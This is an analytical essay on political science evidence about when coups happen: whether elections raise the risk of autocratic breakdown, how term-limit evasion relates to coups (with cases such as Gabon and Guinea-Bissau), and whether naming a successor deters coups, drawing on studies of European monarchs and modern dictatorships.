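These results are compatible with real windows of higher risk, because even a large effect would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 40 countries each hold an election every five years and have a monthly coup risk of 0.25%, which rises fivefold to 1.25% for three months around each election. Over ten years, an observer who knew all this would see the following:

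| | Country-months | Monthly risk | Expected coup attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election windows | 240 | 1.25% | 3.0 |
| All other months | 4,560 | 0.25% | 11.4 |

If the observer raised an alarm in every window, 237 of the 240 alarms would be false. The alarms would also miss about four fifths of the attempts, which would happen in ordinary months because those are so much more common. The observer in this example already knows the exact size of a real effect, so better data would improve the warning only if they revealed something else about the country.

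A country's underlying coup risk matters at least as much as the timing. Burundi's forecast risk of 12% for 2017 works out at about 1.1% a month. A very safe country might face a risk of 0.1% a year, or 0.008% a month, and a fivefold increase in an election month would raise that to 0.04%. An ordinary month in Burundi would still be about 25 times as dangerous as an election month in the safe country. This is the best argument for the structural view, and it holds even if elections cause coups.

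### When a weak warning is still useful

Someone deciding when to take precautions doesn't need to know that a coup is likely. The LSE students point out that the right threshold depends on the cost of a missed coup compared with the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that a coup attempt would do 1,000 units of damage, and that a precaution costs 3 units a month and halves the risk. An example might be requiring a second commander's approval before troops enter the capital. The precaution is worthwhile if

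monthly risk × 0.5 × 1,000 > 3

or whenever the risk is above 0.6%. In the example above, it would pay for itself in election windows but not in other months. Keeping it in place for three months costs 9 units and prevents about 19 units of expected damage. Keeping it for all five years between elections would cost 180 units and prevent only 90.

With these figures, timing changes the decision only in countries where the ordinary risk is between about 0.12% and 0.6% a month, or roughly 1.4% to 7% a year. Ward and Beger's estimate for Russia in 2017, about 6%, falls within this range. A country like Burundi is above 0.6% in ordinary months and should keep the precaution all the time, while a very safe country never needs it.

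Governments also usually know an election date months ahead, which is an advantage over the signals that forecasting models use. Beger and colleagues' estimate for Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013 and February 2014, when President Yanukovych fled. That rise was a much stronger signal than an election date, but it came after the crisis had begun.

The argument for brief precautions assumes that they are easy to carry out and don't provoke anyone. President Obote's attempt to sideline Idi Amin suggests that dismissing suspect commanders before a vote would be both difficult and provocative. The argument also assumes that plotters can't wait. If an election only decides the month of a coup that would have happened anyway, extra guards may delay the attempt until they leave. Researchers could check whether elections only bring coups forward. If they do, attempts should become rarer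 than usual once an election window closes, and the total over several years should stay about the same.

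## Whether elections cause coups or coincide with crises already under way

In March 1982 Guatemala's military government held a presidential election. General Romeo Lucas García, the outgoing ruler, had picked its candidate, Aníbal Guevara, who won as expected. The opposition alleged fraud, and protests and violence spread. On 23 March junior officers overthrew Lucas García, saying they wanted to restore order.

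Knutsen and colleagues give two explanations for the coup in Guatemala. In the first, the election caused the coup by setting off fraud allegations and unrest. The Guatemalan security services had expected the weeks after the vote to be dangerous. In the second, the vote made little difference. Lucas García's choice of Guevara may already have angered part of the army, and those officers might have staged a coup even after an honest count.

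Under the second account, the election may still have caused the coup through its timing, even if the result and the protests did not. Lucas García had to name a candidate that year only because an election was due. The election would be a coincidence only if the army had been about to split for another reason, such as its war against left-wing guerrillas.

### How much more often regimes fall in election years

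Knutsen and colleagues studied 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. Their main analysis covers 3,893 country-years and 199 regime breakdowns. Elections for the country's top office took place in 10% of the country-years, but 35% of the breakdowns happened in those years. When they also counted legislative elections, 22% of the country-years had an election, and 50% of the breakdowns happened in them.

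The table turns these percentages into approximate numbers and risks.

| Type of year | Country-years | Breakdowns | Risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive election | 389 | 70 | 18% |
| All other years | 3,504 | 129 | 3.7% |
| – legislative election only | 467 | 30 | 6% |
| – no national election | 3,037 | 99 | 3.3% |

The risk in executive-election years was nearly five times the risk in all other years. Knutsen and colleagues were surprised that legislative elections seemed about as destabilizing as executive ones. But 98% of presidential elections coincide with a legislative one, so the two results partly describe the same events. The rough split in the table suggests that regimes are in much more danger when the top office is up for election.

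Election years may differ from other years in ways unrelated to voting. Knutsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for income, economic growth, natural resources, the size of the army, the regime's age and how democratic the surrounding region was. In one model, the risk of breakdown is five times as high in an election year as five years after an election. They report that in a second model the risk is seven times as high in election years as in other years.

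The sevenfold figure doesn't match the published estimate. The model is a logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The coefficient for an election year is 1.696, so an election multiplies the odds of breakdown by *e*^1.696, or about 5.5. If *p* is the risk in an ordinary year, the risk itself is multiplied by

5.5 / (1 − *p* + 5.5*p*)

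This ratio is always less than 5.5. With *p* at 3.7%, it is about 4.7, close to the raw ratio in the table. A sevenfold increase is within the margin of error but above the model's estimate. The fivefold figure from the first model is consistent with that model's coefficients. *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Wig, Nygård and Knutsen, 2017), which summarizes the study for a general audience, also gives the fivefold figure.

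Some of these breakdowns were handovers that the ruler had already agreed to. A junta that decides to give up power usually arranges an election to choose its successor, so the regime ends in an election year even though the election didn't cause it to end. When Knutsen and colleagues stopped counting cases in which the incumbent did not run, the association weakened but remained strong. Their coefficients imply that the odds of breakdown in an election year were about 5.1 times the odds five years later before this change, and about 3.3 times after it.

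### Why a breakdown is not the same as a coup

These figures include regime breakdowns of every kind, not only coups. In the Philippines in 1986, the official count gave Ferdinand Marcos a narrow victory in a snap election, and he stepped down after mass protests. The figures would count this as a breakdown in an election year, just as they would if officers had seized power.

Knutsen and colleagues also tried leaving out every breakdown that led to democracy, which removes most opposition victories. The higher risk in election years often remained, but not always. They point out that this leaves far fewer breakdowns to analyse, so an unclear result is not surprising.

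The measure also omits some coups. The regime data don't record Guatemala's 1982 coup as a breakdown, so the main analysis treats the regime as having survived that year's election. Knutsen and colleagues think the coup could count as a breakdown, because power passed from an established party to a group of junior officers, but recoding it does not change their results.

Elections may have a different effect on the coups that the measure leaves out. Kim and Sudduth argue in *Political Institutions and Coups in Dictatorships* that nominally democratic institutions reduce coups that only replace the leader, but not coups against the whole regime, because they give the ruler's allies other ways to deal with an incompetent or greedy leader. If regular elections work like this, a study of breakdowns would include the coups that elections provoke but miss those they prevent. Wig and Rød's finding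 that coup attempts follow weak election results for the government is narrower but more direct evidence about coups.

### A test that uses elections in other countries

A government might call an election because it is already in trouble. To separate the effect of the election from that of the trouble, Knutsen and colleagues needed an instrument, which is something that makes an election more likely but has no other connection with the regime's stability. They used the share of neighbouring autocracies, and of autocracies worldwide, that held elections in the same year.

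Governments often copy one another or face the same international pressure to hold a vote. A dictator might hold an election this year partly because three neighbours are doing so, a reason that doesn't come from quarrels in the dictator's own army. If regimes break down more often in years when foreign elections make a domestic one more likely, the elections themselves are probably causing the breakdowns.

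This works only if foreign elections affect a regime solely by making it more likely to hold an election itself. Knutsen and colleagues note that this could fail if an election next door caused unrest that spread across the border, and the government then called an election to calm it. They tried to account for this by adjusting for recent breakdowns in the region.

Other causes haven't been ruled out. Opposition groups can learn how to organize protests by watching a neighbour's election, even if their own country isn't holding one. In the early 1990s, foreign donors pressed African governments to hold elections and also became less willing to keep dictators in power. Losing that support could have weakened a regime whether or not it held an election.

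With only the neighbours' elections as an instrument, the estimated effect of an election year was large but not statistically significant. Knutsen and colleagues then tried seven instruments together and kept the two that best predicted elections. Of the four versions that used this pair, three gave a significant effect at the 5% level and the fourth just missed it. The two instruments also gave compatible answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but both measure foreign elections, so a flaw they share would not show up in this check.

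The result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Taken at face value, one of the preferred estimates implies that an election year raises the risk of breakdown from 3.7% to about 48%, but the margin of error runs from under 5% to about 95%. The estimate also applies only to regimes that hold elections partly because other countries do, so a dictator who ignores foreign trends may face a different risk.

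Knutsen and colleagues estimate that a hidden cause would have to explain about half of the joint variation in elections and breakdowns to produce their main result. That is a demanding requirement, since many autocracies hold elections every four or five years whether or not they are in crisis.

This bias would make harmless elections look dangerous only if less stable autocracies held elections more often. The paper says that more stable autocracies would have to hold them more often, which seems backwards because that would make elections look safer than they are.

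### Whether elections only change the date

If elections only bring forward breakdowns that would have happened anyway, the years after an election should be unusually safe. Knutsen and colleagues find some sign of this in several models, where regimes become safer than usual a few years after an election. They think elections strengthen the regimes that survive them, for example by showing rulers where the opposition lives and by giving the ruling party practice in mobilizing supporters. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which won the 1982 presidential election with 74% of the vote, used elections this way to stay in power for decades.

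At most part of the increase seems to come from elections bringing forward breakdowns that would have happened later anyway. The risk is about 14 percentage points higher in an executive-election year than in other years. For the next four years to offset this, the risk in each would have to fall by about 3.5 points, from 3.7% to almost nothing. In the second model, the estimated fall in the odds is only 9% and could easily be due to chance. The estimate is 41% in a version that adjusts for how democratic each regime is, but even that would offset less than half of the increase.

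The evidence for calm in the years after an election is weaker than the evidence for danger in the election year. The calm mostly loses statistical significance when Knutsen and colleagues use foreign elections as instruments, and a modest hidden bias would be enough to remove it. Some of it may also arise only because the most fragile regimes had already fallen in the election year.

Another of their models estimates from the data how the risk changes over time. The stabilizing effect outweighs the destabilizing one after about six years, or about four if legislative elections are included. Dictatorships hold some kind of national election every five years on average, so many would have little time to benefit before the next vote.

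The pattern appears only in elections where more than one party may legally compete, though there are too few elections without legal competition to be sure. This supports the idea that elections help opponents coordinate. But rulers might allow opposition parties when they are already under pressure, in which case the crisis would explain both the competition and the breakdown.

### Rulers who choose the date

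Elections look more likely to cause coups than they are because some are held when a government is already in crisis. A government that is losing control may call an early vote to regain its authority, as Ferdinand Marcos did with the Philippine election of early 1986. A regime that has already collapsed may hold one before giving up power, as Argentina's junta did after losing the Falklands War.

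Other rulers create the opposite bias. Higashijima (2019) argues that autocrats call early elections when they can use them to display strength. If so, many elections take place when a coup is unlikely, and a simple comparison would understate how much elections raise the risk of a coup. The direction of the overall bias depends on which motive is more common.

A newer dataset makes it possible to separate these cases. *Election Timing across Autocracy and Democracy (ETAD)*, by Higashijima, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), covers 3,127 national elections in 148 countries between 1945 and 2023. It records the date each election took place, the date originally planned and the reason for any change. The reasons listed in their *Codebook for ETAD (v.1)* (2025) include a coup, a civil war, and a leader's assassination or natural death.

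A coup can change the date of an election, so the two may fall close together even when the election didn't cause the coup. For example, officers might seize power in May and hold an election that November.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by using the planned election date instead of the actual one, because a date fixed four or five years earlier can't be a response to a current crisis. If elections cause coups, attempts should cluster around planned dates, including those of elections that didn't take place on time. If crises cause both elections and coups, the clustering should be strongest around elections that governments moved and weak around those held on schedule. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on coup attempts yet. It would need a separate list of cancelled elections, because ETAD lists only elections that governments eventually held.

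The planned date wouldn't remove every doubt, because politicians can see a scheduled election coming and may save their quarrels for it, as Guatemala's officers perhaps did. But a quarrel that arises because an election is scheduled is one way an election can cause a coup.

Dictators may also time elections to protect themselves. Nygård (2020), in *Timing Matters*, finds that electoral autocracies last longer when they hold elections at less regular intervals. He argues that opponents find it harder to organize around a date they can't predict. However, a ruler who can move an election without provoking a revolt is probably already strong, and Nygård's tests only partly correct for this.

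The pandemic may offer a cleaner comparison, because infections gave governments a reason to delay elections that had little to do with their armies. *When Elections Wait* (Lee, 2025) reports that more than 150 countries had elections scheduled in the pandemic's first two years, and that about half of those elections had to be postponed. Comparing coup attempts in countries that postponed with attempts in those that voted on time could show how delay affects coup attempts, provided the comparison allows for governments that used the virus as an excuse.

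### Evading term limits

Rulers who reach the end of their last permitted term often change the rules. In *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a 2026 report for the democracy organization Freedom House, Grothe and Vaughan find that in at least 36 countries the current head of state has altered term limits or benefited from such changes. They argue that these changes can invite military coups. In Honduras in 2009, for example, the army arrested and exiled President Manuel Zelaya when he tried to hold a referendum on abolishing term limits.

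In 2020 President Alpha Condé of Guinea introduced a new constitution that reset his term count, and that October he won a third term in a violent election. ISS Africa's *Constitutional coups predispose states to military coups* reports that 21 people died in the unrest. Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Condé in September 2021, eleven months after the vote, which is too late for most definitions of an election window. If Condé's third term caused the coup, it did so by slowly eroding his support rather than through the tension of the weeks around polling day.

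In April 2023 the government of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, brought back single-round voting, which many critics thought was meant to spare him a runoff against a divided opposition. The country voted on 26 August, with the internet shut down and few observers present. The authorities declared Bongo the winner, and on 30 August the army announced that it had taken power, saying the election had not been credible.

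The timing of the 2023 coup in Gabon leaves little doubt that the election influenced when the officers acted. Their stated reason is weaker evidence, because anyone who seizes power needs a justification. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who led the coup, commanded the guard that protected President Ali Bongo. The government had been vulnerable for some time. Bongo had a stroke in 2018, and a few soldiers attempted a coup the following January. The election may have given insiders a good moment to remove a weak president they already had reasons to replace.

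Of the eight African countries that had coups between 2015 and mid-2024, five (Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Sudan and Zimbabwe) had leaders who had evaded term limits, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023). The strength of this evidence also depends on how many leaders evaded term limits and did not suffer a coup. The center lists 14 more countries in that group.

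| African countries | Number | Had a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Leader evaded term limits | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Term limits in place and not evaded | 27 | 3 (11%) |

Coups were more than twice as common where leaders had evaded the limits. But there were so few cases that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six.

Evading term limits and coups may also have a common cause. Ten of the 14 leaders who evaded term limits and stayed in power had taken office through a coup, a civil conflict or the support of the military. Where soldiers already decide who governs, constitutional limits are weak and coups are common, even if neither causes the other. ISS Africa counts 24 attempts between 2002 and 2023 to extend power by amending African constitutions, 19 of which succeeded. It also says that cause and effect are hard to establish.

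A much larger study appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, 2021) examined 3,409 leaders who governed between 1875 and 2015 and found that removing term limits reduces a leader's risk of losing office by more than 40%. Among leaders who changed their constitutions, those who removed term limits lasted about ten years on average, compared with about two for the rest.

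But a leader has to survive long enough to remove a term limit. Suppose every leader faces a 20% risk of losing office each year, and everyone who completes four years abolishes term limits. Leaders who abolished the limits would last nine years on average and the others only about 2.2, even if abolishing them had no effect on the risk. This is close to the difference that Maboudi and colleagues report. Their statistical model gives each leader one fixed value for whether they removed term limits, so it probably has the same problem.

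Their result also combines every way of losing office. Abolishing term limits removes one of the most common peaceful exits, so a leader's overall risk of losing office could fall even as the risk of a coup rose. For example, if the yearly chance of a peaceful exit fell from 15% to 5% and the chance of a coup rose from 2% to 4%, the total would fall from 17% to 9%. To find out whether evading term limits provokes coups, researchers would have to follow leaders from the moment their last term was due to end and count coup attempts separately. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* could be a starting point because it traces the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000.

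### The uncounted election in Guinea-Bissau

When Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025, the election was a year late and the president's mandate had expired. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had postponed the vote from November 2024 and, with the help of a Supreme Court ruling, extended his mandate from February to September 2025. The authorities had also barred major opposition parties from running.

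Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, both claimed victory before there was an official result. Officers arrested Embaló and took power on 26 November, the day before the electoral commission was due to publish provisional results.

A crisis was clearly under way long before the vote. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, had sent mediators to help settle the dispute over the election date, and Embaló had threatened to expel them. Yet the officers did nothing when his original mandate expired in February, or when the extension ended in September. They acted on the last day before a result could give either man an official claim to have won. This strongly suggests that the election determined the date of the coup. It does not show whether the officers would have left Embaló alone if he had postponed the vote again.

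Salah Ben Hammou notes in allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Coup* that Guinea-Bissau's army also intervened during electoral uncertainty in 2003 and 2012. The 2012 coup came between the two rounds of a presidential election. Ben Hammou thinks the timing of the latest coup strongly suggests that it was meant to prevent or cancel a victory for Dias.

If so, the officers had a good reason not to wait. Once the commission had announced a win for Dias, he could have demanded the support of army units and foreign governments as president-elect. The day before the announcement, there were only two rival claims to victory. Studies that look for coups after bad election results for the government would misclassify this case because there was no official result.

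Many observers suspect that Embaló helped arrange the coup, or at least approved it, because he expected to lose the election. Grothe and Vaughan report that some civil society experts think the purpose was to interrupt the processing of the results. Ben Hammou says there is no definitive evidence of Embaló's involvement. But he points to earlier rulers who instigated coups against their own governments to escape an election result or prevent unrest, as in Bolivia in 1951 and Sudan in 1958.

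The new junta chose Embaló's allies to fill its government, which fits this suspicion. It also fits the simpler explanation that officers who had done well under Embaló feared what Dias would do and acted for themselves. Either way, Embaló lost the presidency and has not returned to it, so if he planned the coup to stay in power, the officers broke their agreement with him.

The answer affects whether this event belongs in the data. If Embaló staged his own overthrow to cancel an election, it resembles a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne exclude. If the officers acted alone, it is one of the clearest recent examples of a coup caused by an election. Coders will have to choose without knowing what the president and his generals said to each other.

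The junta promised a one-year transition and scheduled new elections for 6 December 2026. On the first anniversary of the coup, the junta's leader, General Horta Inta-a, postponed them to 26 November 2028, saying that the country lacked the money and technical means to hold them (ABC News, *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026). Dias still says that he won in 2025 and is still asking for the results (The Rio Times, *Guinea-Bissau Opposition Demands Results*, 2026).

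## Whether naming a successor makes a coup less likely

An election can settle who rules next, and officers in Guinea-Bissau stopped their country's election a day before the first results were due. An autocrat can also settle it by naming an heir. Several political scientists think naming an heir protects rulers from coups, yet most rulers don't do it. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee, 2026) finds that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023.

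### The crown prince problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the crown prince problem, which explains why a ruler might hesitate to name an heir. An heir gains the means to remove the ruler, because ministers and officers begin to court the person they expect to serve next. The heir also has a motive, since a coup brings power sooner, and an heir who waits may die first or fall out of favour.

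When a ruler has no heir, insiders expect a fight after the ruler dies, and the losers may go to prison or be killed. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) point out in *Delivering Stability* that someone who stages a successful coup before then is likely to become the person others rally around, so a coup may look safer than waiting.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, avoids both dangers because everyone knows who the heir is and he is young enough to wait. To see why age matters, suppose that a king of 60 will die at 75, and that his heir will also live to 75. Suppose also that a coup has a 50% chance of success, and that a plotter who fails never rules.

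| Heir | Years in power if he waits | Expected years if he attempts a coup now |
|---|---|---|
| Son aged 30 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Brother aged 55 | 5 | 10 |

The brother does better to attempt a coup, while the son does better to wait as long as he is sure of his place. If there is a 3% chance each year that the king will replace him, his chance of still being heir after 15 years is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%. Waiting then gives him an expected 19 years on the throne, and he does better to attempt a coup. Primogeniture reassures the son because the king can't easily change the heir. A president who can dismiss a vice-president by decree can't offer the same assurance.

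Zhou (2023) argues in *Last step to the throne* that a fixed order of succession can make conflict between ruler and heir more likely, because the ruler can't switch to a less threatening heir. In Zhou's model, the ruler becomes less tolerant of the heir's growing power but has little reason to replace the heir once the ruler is near death, so conflict is most likely in the middle of their relationship.

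Naming one heir also disappoints everyone else who hoped for the job. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that a coup may then be their only way to become ruler. In Lee's model, these insiders may stage a coup before the heir has time to build up power. Mexican presidents avoided the problem by pretending to consider three or four ministers until the last moment. Mexico had eleven peaceful handovers under this system between 1934 and 2000.

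The main argument that naming a successor makes a coup less likely is what Kai Konrad and Vai-Lam Mui call the barrier effect. A general who wants power has to defeat the heir as well as the ruler, and the heir will usually defend an arrangement that promises him the succession. Lee objects that this assumes the heir will be loyal, when he might join the general instead.

A named heir may not reassure the ruler's supporters either. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, Goldring and Ward (2025) argue that dictators with highly personal power help the heir build a following outside their own inner circle. Once in office, the heir relies on these new people and pushes the old inner circle aside. Knowing who will rule next therefore doesn't improve the old circle's chances of keeping their places.

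### Eight centuries of European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture. In others, nobles elected the monarch, usually from the royal family, or the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before any of his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The yearly risks in the last row are the share of monarchs deposed divided by the average length of a reign.

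| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Approximate yearly risk of deposition | 0.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

Monarchies that chose primogeniture may have been more stable for other reasons. To account for this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time and adjusted for parliaments, religion and foreign threats. The hazard of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was about 2.6 times as high under inheritance by brothers as under election. They conclude that a ruler was better off with no clear heir than with an heir of about the ruler's own age.

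This comparison depends on the 12 states that changed their rule, and perhaps kings introduced primogeniture only once they were strong. Kokkonen and Sundell's coding also attributes some of primogeniture's failures to the old rule, because they count a new succession law only if it produced at least one orderly succession and the new monarch survived the first year. If a king introduced primogeniture and rivals overthrew his son within months, the overthrow counts under the old rule.

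Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap in the table. Most states never changed their succession rule, so few of the 451 monarchs can have introduced primogeniture themselves. It was therefore rarely in place because the reigning king had felt safe enough to adopt it.

The evidence that the heir's patience explains the difference is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by their sons. But a man who overthrows his brother often becomes the next king, so the deposition may explain why the brother succeeded. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem.

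They also looked at 44 rulers of nine modern monarchies. Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which practise primogeniture, had not deposed any of these rulers, while the other six countries had each deposed at least one. These figures leave out failed attempts. Moroccan soldiers tried to overthrow King Hassan II in 1971 and 1972, so primogeniture may have deterred plotters less than the record of depositions suggests.

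### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

Few modern dictators can rely on primogeniture. Lee finds hereditary succession in only about 3% of cases, so most research on recent decades concerns constitutions and vice-presidents.

*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2017) finds that dictators face fewer coup attempts when institutions govern the succession. Frantz and Stein argue that such rules give some ambitious insiders more to gain from waiting than from plotting, which makes it harder for plotters to work together. As Lee explains their argument, a minister who hears of a plot can expect to move up the line of succession by betraying it, so plotters have to be more careful about whom they ask.

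Rulers may adopt succession rules in circumstances that already affect the risk of a coup. Frantz and Stein address this with instrumental variables, as Knutsen and colleagues did for elections, and their result holds.

*Constraining Dictatorship* (Meng, 2020) begins by comparing Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania's constitution came to name the vice-president as successor, and its presidents seldom replaced their vice-presidents. Guinea's constitution had no clear succession procedure, and President Sékou Touré kept reshuffling his defence ministers. When he died in 1984, the army seized power, dissolved the party and abolished the constitution. In Tanzania, Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office two days after President John Magufuli died in March 2021.

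Meng's explanation starts from the crown prince problem, in which a vice-president with money, staff and allies is a threat to the president. Other insiders can trust the president to keep promises because, if the president cheats them, they already have someone to rally around. This resembles the power-sharing bargain in Svolik's model, except that the ruler deliberately makes the allies' threat more credible.

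In data on 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010, Meng finds that initially weak leaders who accepted such constraints faced fewer coup attempts and lasted longer than weak leaders who did not. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Meng also finds that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions if they formally named the vice-president as successor, but that naming someone without a power base did not help.

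That last result is a problem for rulers, because an heir strong enough to take over peacefully may be strong enough to take over early. Wescott (2021), in a review of Meng's book, notes that some rulers choose a weak heir for their own safety. This may protect them while they live but leave a successor whom the generals can ignore.

### Whether rulers name heirs because they are already safe

Meng argues that weak rulers adopt succession rules because they need to reassure powerful allies, while secure rulers have no reason to. Sharman argues the opposite, that only a ruler who already controls the army can risk appointing a vice-president. The post is a valuable reward for an ally, but it creates a rival, and because it goes to only one person, it can't save a ruler whom many people want to overthrow.

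This disagreement affects how to interpret the earlier findings. If rulers in danger are more likely to name heirs, a simple comparison of rulers with and without heirs understates how much naming an heir protects them. If safe rulers are more likely to name heirs, the comparison may show a protective effect even when there is none.

To test this, Sharman first estimated the risk of a successful coup in 103 autocracies for each year between 1961 and 2006. He used a random forest, a machine-learning method, to average the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. The inputs included the ruler's age, national income, population and whether the country had a ruling party, but not whether it had a vice-president. The model gave a higher risk to a year with a coup than to a year without one 89% of the time.

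He then tested whether the same country was less likely to have a vice-president in years when its estimated coup risk was higher. A rise of 10 percentage points in coup risk lowered the chance of having a vice-president by between 3.8 and 5.5 points, depending on the other factors in the analysis. Only 20% of the yearly observations had a vice-president.

The effect could badly distort a simple comparison, even though it looks modest. Sharman's figures imply that, within a given country, the estimated risk of a successful coup was about two percentage points lower in years with a vice-president. The average risk was 4%. Vice-presidents would therefore appear to reduce the risk by about two fifths even if they had no effect on coups.

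One of Sharman's own examples suggests another explanation. El Salvador had a vice-president until October 1979, when officers overthrew the government and suspended the post. The estimated coup risk rose from 20% in 1979 to 45% in 1980, then fell to 11% in 1981. The junta named a new vice-president in December 1980. Sharman reads this as a government filling the post once the danger had fallen. But the post was empty because of a coup, not because a president felt too weak to have an heir.

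New juntas often suspend the constitution, and with it the vice-presidency. The same upheaval can also raise the estimated risk of a coup by damaging the economy or removing the ruling party. Sharman's result holds when he adjusts for parties and legislatures, which is reassuring. Excluding the first year or two after each coup would show more clearly whether rulers themselves avoid naming heirs when they are in danger.

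The cases of early adoption don't clearly favour either side. Wescott reports that African rulers usually adopted succession procedures in their first year and seldom revoked them. This counts against Sharman's argument if new rulers are especially vulnerable, but Koga's argument about the lull after a successful coup implies that some of them are unusually safe. In another review of Meng's book, Wojtanik points out that the founding presidents Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania adopted succession rules despite being powerful, as Sharman would expect.

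Sharman calls the earlier evidence that succession rules reduce coup risk "potentially spurious." The objection most weakens simple comparisons between rulers with and without heirs. Meng's finding on coup attempts is less vulnerable to it because it compares weak leaders with other weak leaders, but those who could risk appointing a vice-president may still have been the least weak. Frantz and Stein used an instrumental variable to address this kind of objection, so their result stands if the instrument is valid. Most of the European monarchs inherited their succession rule, and Sharman's test covers only modern vice-presidents.

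Even if his objection is right, succession rules could still help once a ruler has died or resigned. Sharman himself says in a later paper, *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (2024), that these rules make a coup less likely if a vacancy occurs. In Tanzania, Vice-President Hassan's quick swearing-in could have helped to prevent a coup even if having a vice-president had never made Magufuli any safer.

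### Coups within the regime and coups against it

The effect of an heir may also depend on who is plotting. Kim and Sudduth studied 118 autocracies between 1946 and 2010 and separated 117 attempted reshuffling coups, which replace only the leader, from 193 attempted regime-change coups.

A party that supported the regime reduced the yearly chance of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%. The reduction was larger where the party's leadership could make policy independently of the ruler. Parties had no clear effect on regime-change attempts, and the results for legislatures were similar.

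Kim and Sudduth argue that party meetings let insiders restrain a greedy ruler but don't help a captain in a provincial garrison who wants to remove the whole leadership. The party may mobilise crowds against his coup, which should deter him, but the party's privileges also give him more to resent.

Their claim that institutions have no meaningful effect on regime-change coups is weaker than it sounds, because they count an effect as meaningful only if it would prevent at least 80% of attempts. Their estimate for parties is compatible with effects ranging from a 45% fall in the odds of a regime-change attempt to a 20% rise, so parties might prevent a substantial share of these attempts.

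In some ways, succession rules should follow the same pattern. A minister who is third in line has a reason to wait, but the provincial captain isn't in line. A clear succession may even make the captain more impatient, because he can no longer hope that the regime will collapse when the ruler dies. If rules halved reshuffling attempts and left the others unchanged, the total would fall by only about a fifth.

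But a party can give many insiders a share of power, whereas only one person can be next in line. The insiders who are passed over are the most likely to attempt a reshuffling coup. Succession rules could therefore do less than parties to prevent these coups, or even provoke them.

Succession rules may do more to prevent regime-change coups when the ruler has just died. In Guinea in 1984, a coup of this kind succeeded before the government had agreed on a successor. An heir with authority over ministers and troops might have prevented that delay. The barrier effect also applies here, because an heir may be able to bargain with fellow insiders but loses everything if outsiders overthrow the regime.

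Frantz and Stein's main result concerns coup attempts in general, so it can't show whether succession rules work mainly by making insiders patient or by filling a vacancy quickly. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis with Kim and Sudduth's two kinds of coup, reshuffling and regime-change, and by separating attempts against a living ruler from those in the weeks after a death. If the rules mainly make insiders patient, they should reduce reshuffling attempts during a ruler's lifetime. If they mainly fill a vacancy quickly, most of the benefit should come after the ruler has gone, and should include fewer regime-change coups.

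### The dismissal of Zimbabwe's vice-president

Robert Mugabe introduced Zimbabwe's vice-presidency in 1987, just after absorbing the main opposition party and gaining control of almost all senior appointments. Sharman uses him as an example of a ruler secure enough to have an heir. Mugabe added a second vice-presidency in 1990, which went to leaders of the party he had absorbed.

From 2004 Mugabe also set possible successors against each other. Joice Mujuru was vice-president, and her rival was Emmerson Mnangagwa. In December 2014 Mugabe dismissed Mujuru and gave her post to Mnangagwa. Mugabe's wife, Grace, soon became Mnangagwa's main rival.

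On 6 November 2017 Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa too, and Mnangagwa fled the country. A week later the head of the armed forces, General Constantino Chiwenga, publicly demanded an end to the purge of party members who had fought in the war of independence. Troops moved into the capital on the night of 14 November. Mugabe resigned on 21 November, and Mnangagwa became president three days later. The ruling party stayed in power, so this was a reshuffling coup.

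The sequence fits the example of the king's son. While Mnangagwa was vice-president to a man of 93, he had good reason to wait. After his dismissal he no longer had that reason, but he still had the allies he had made in the army over decades in government. His dismissal also cleared the way for Grace Mugabe, whom many of those allies opposed, to succeed her husband. Because Mugabe removed one heir and advanced another at the same time, we can't tell from this case which change led the generals to act.

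Mujuru's dismissal three years earlier shows that removing an heir isn't enough to cause a coup. She had been vice-president for ten years, much longer than Mnangagwa, yet the army did nothing for her. Her husband, a former army commander who might have rallied officers to her side, had died in 2011. Mugabe was also younger in 2014, and insiders who disliked her dismissal could still hope that Mnangagwa would succeed him.

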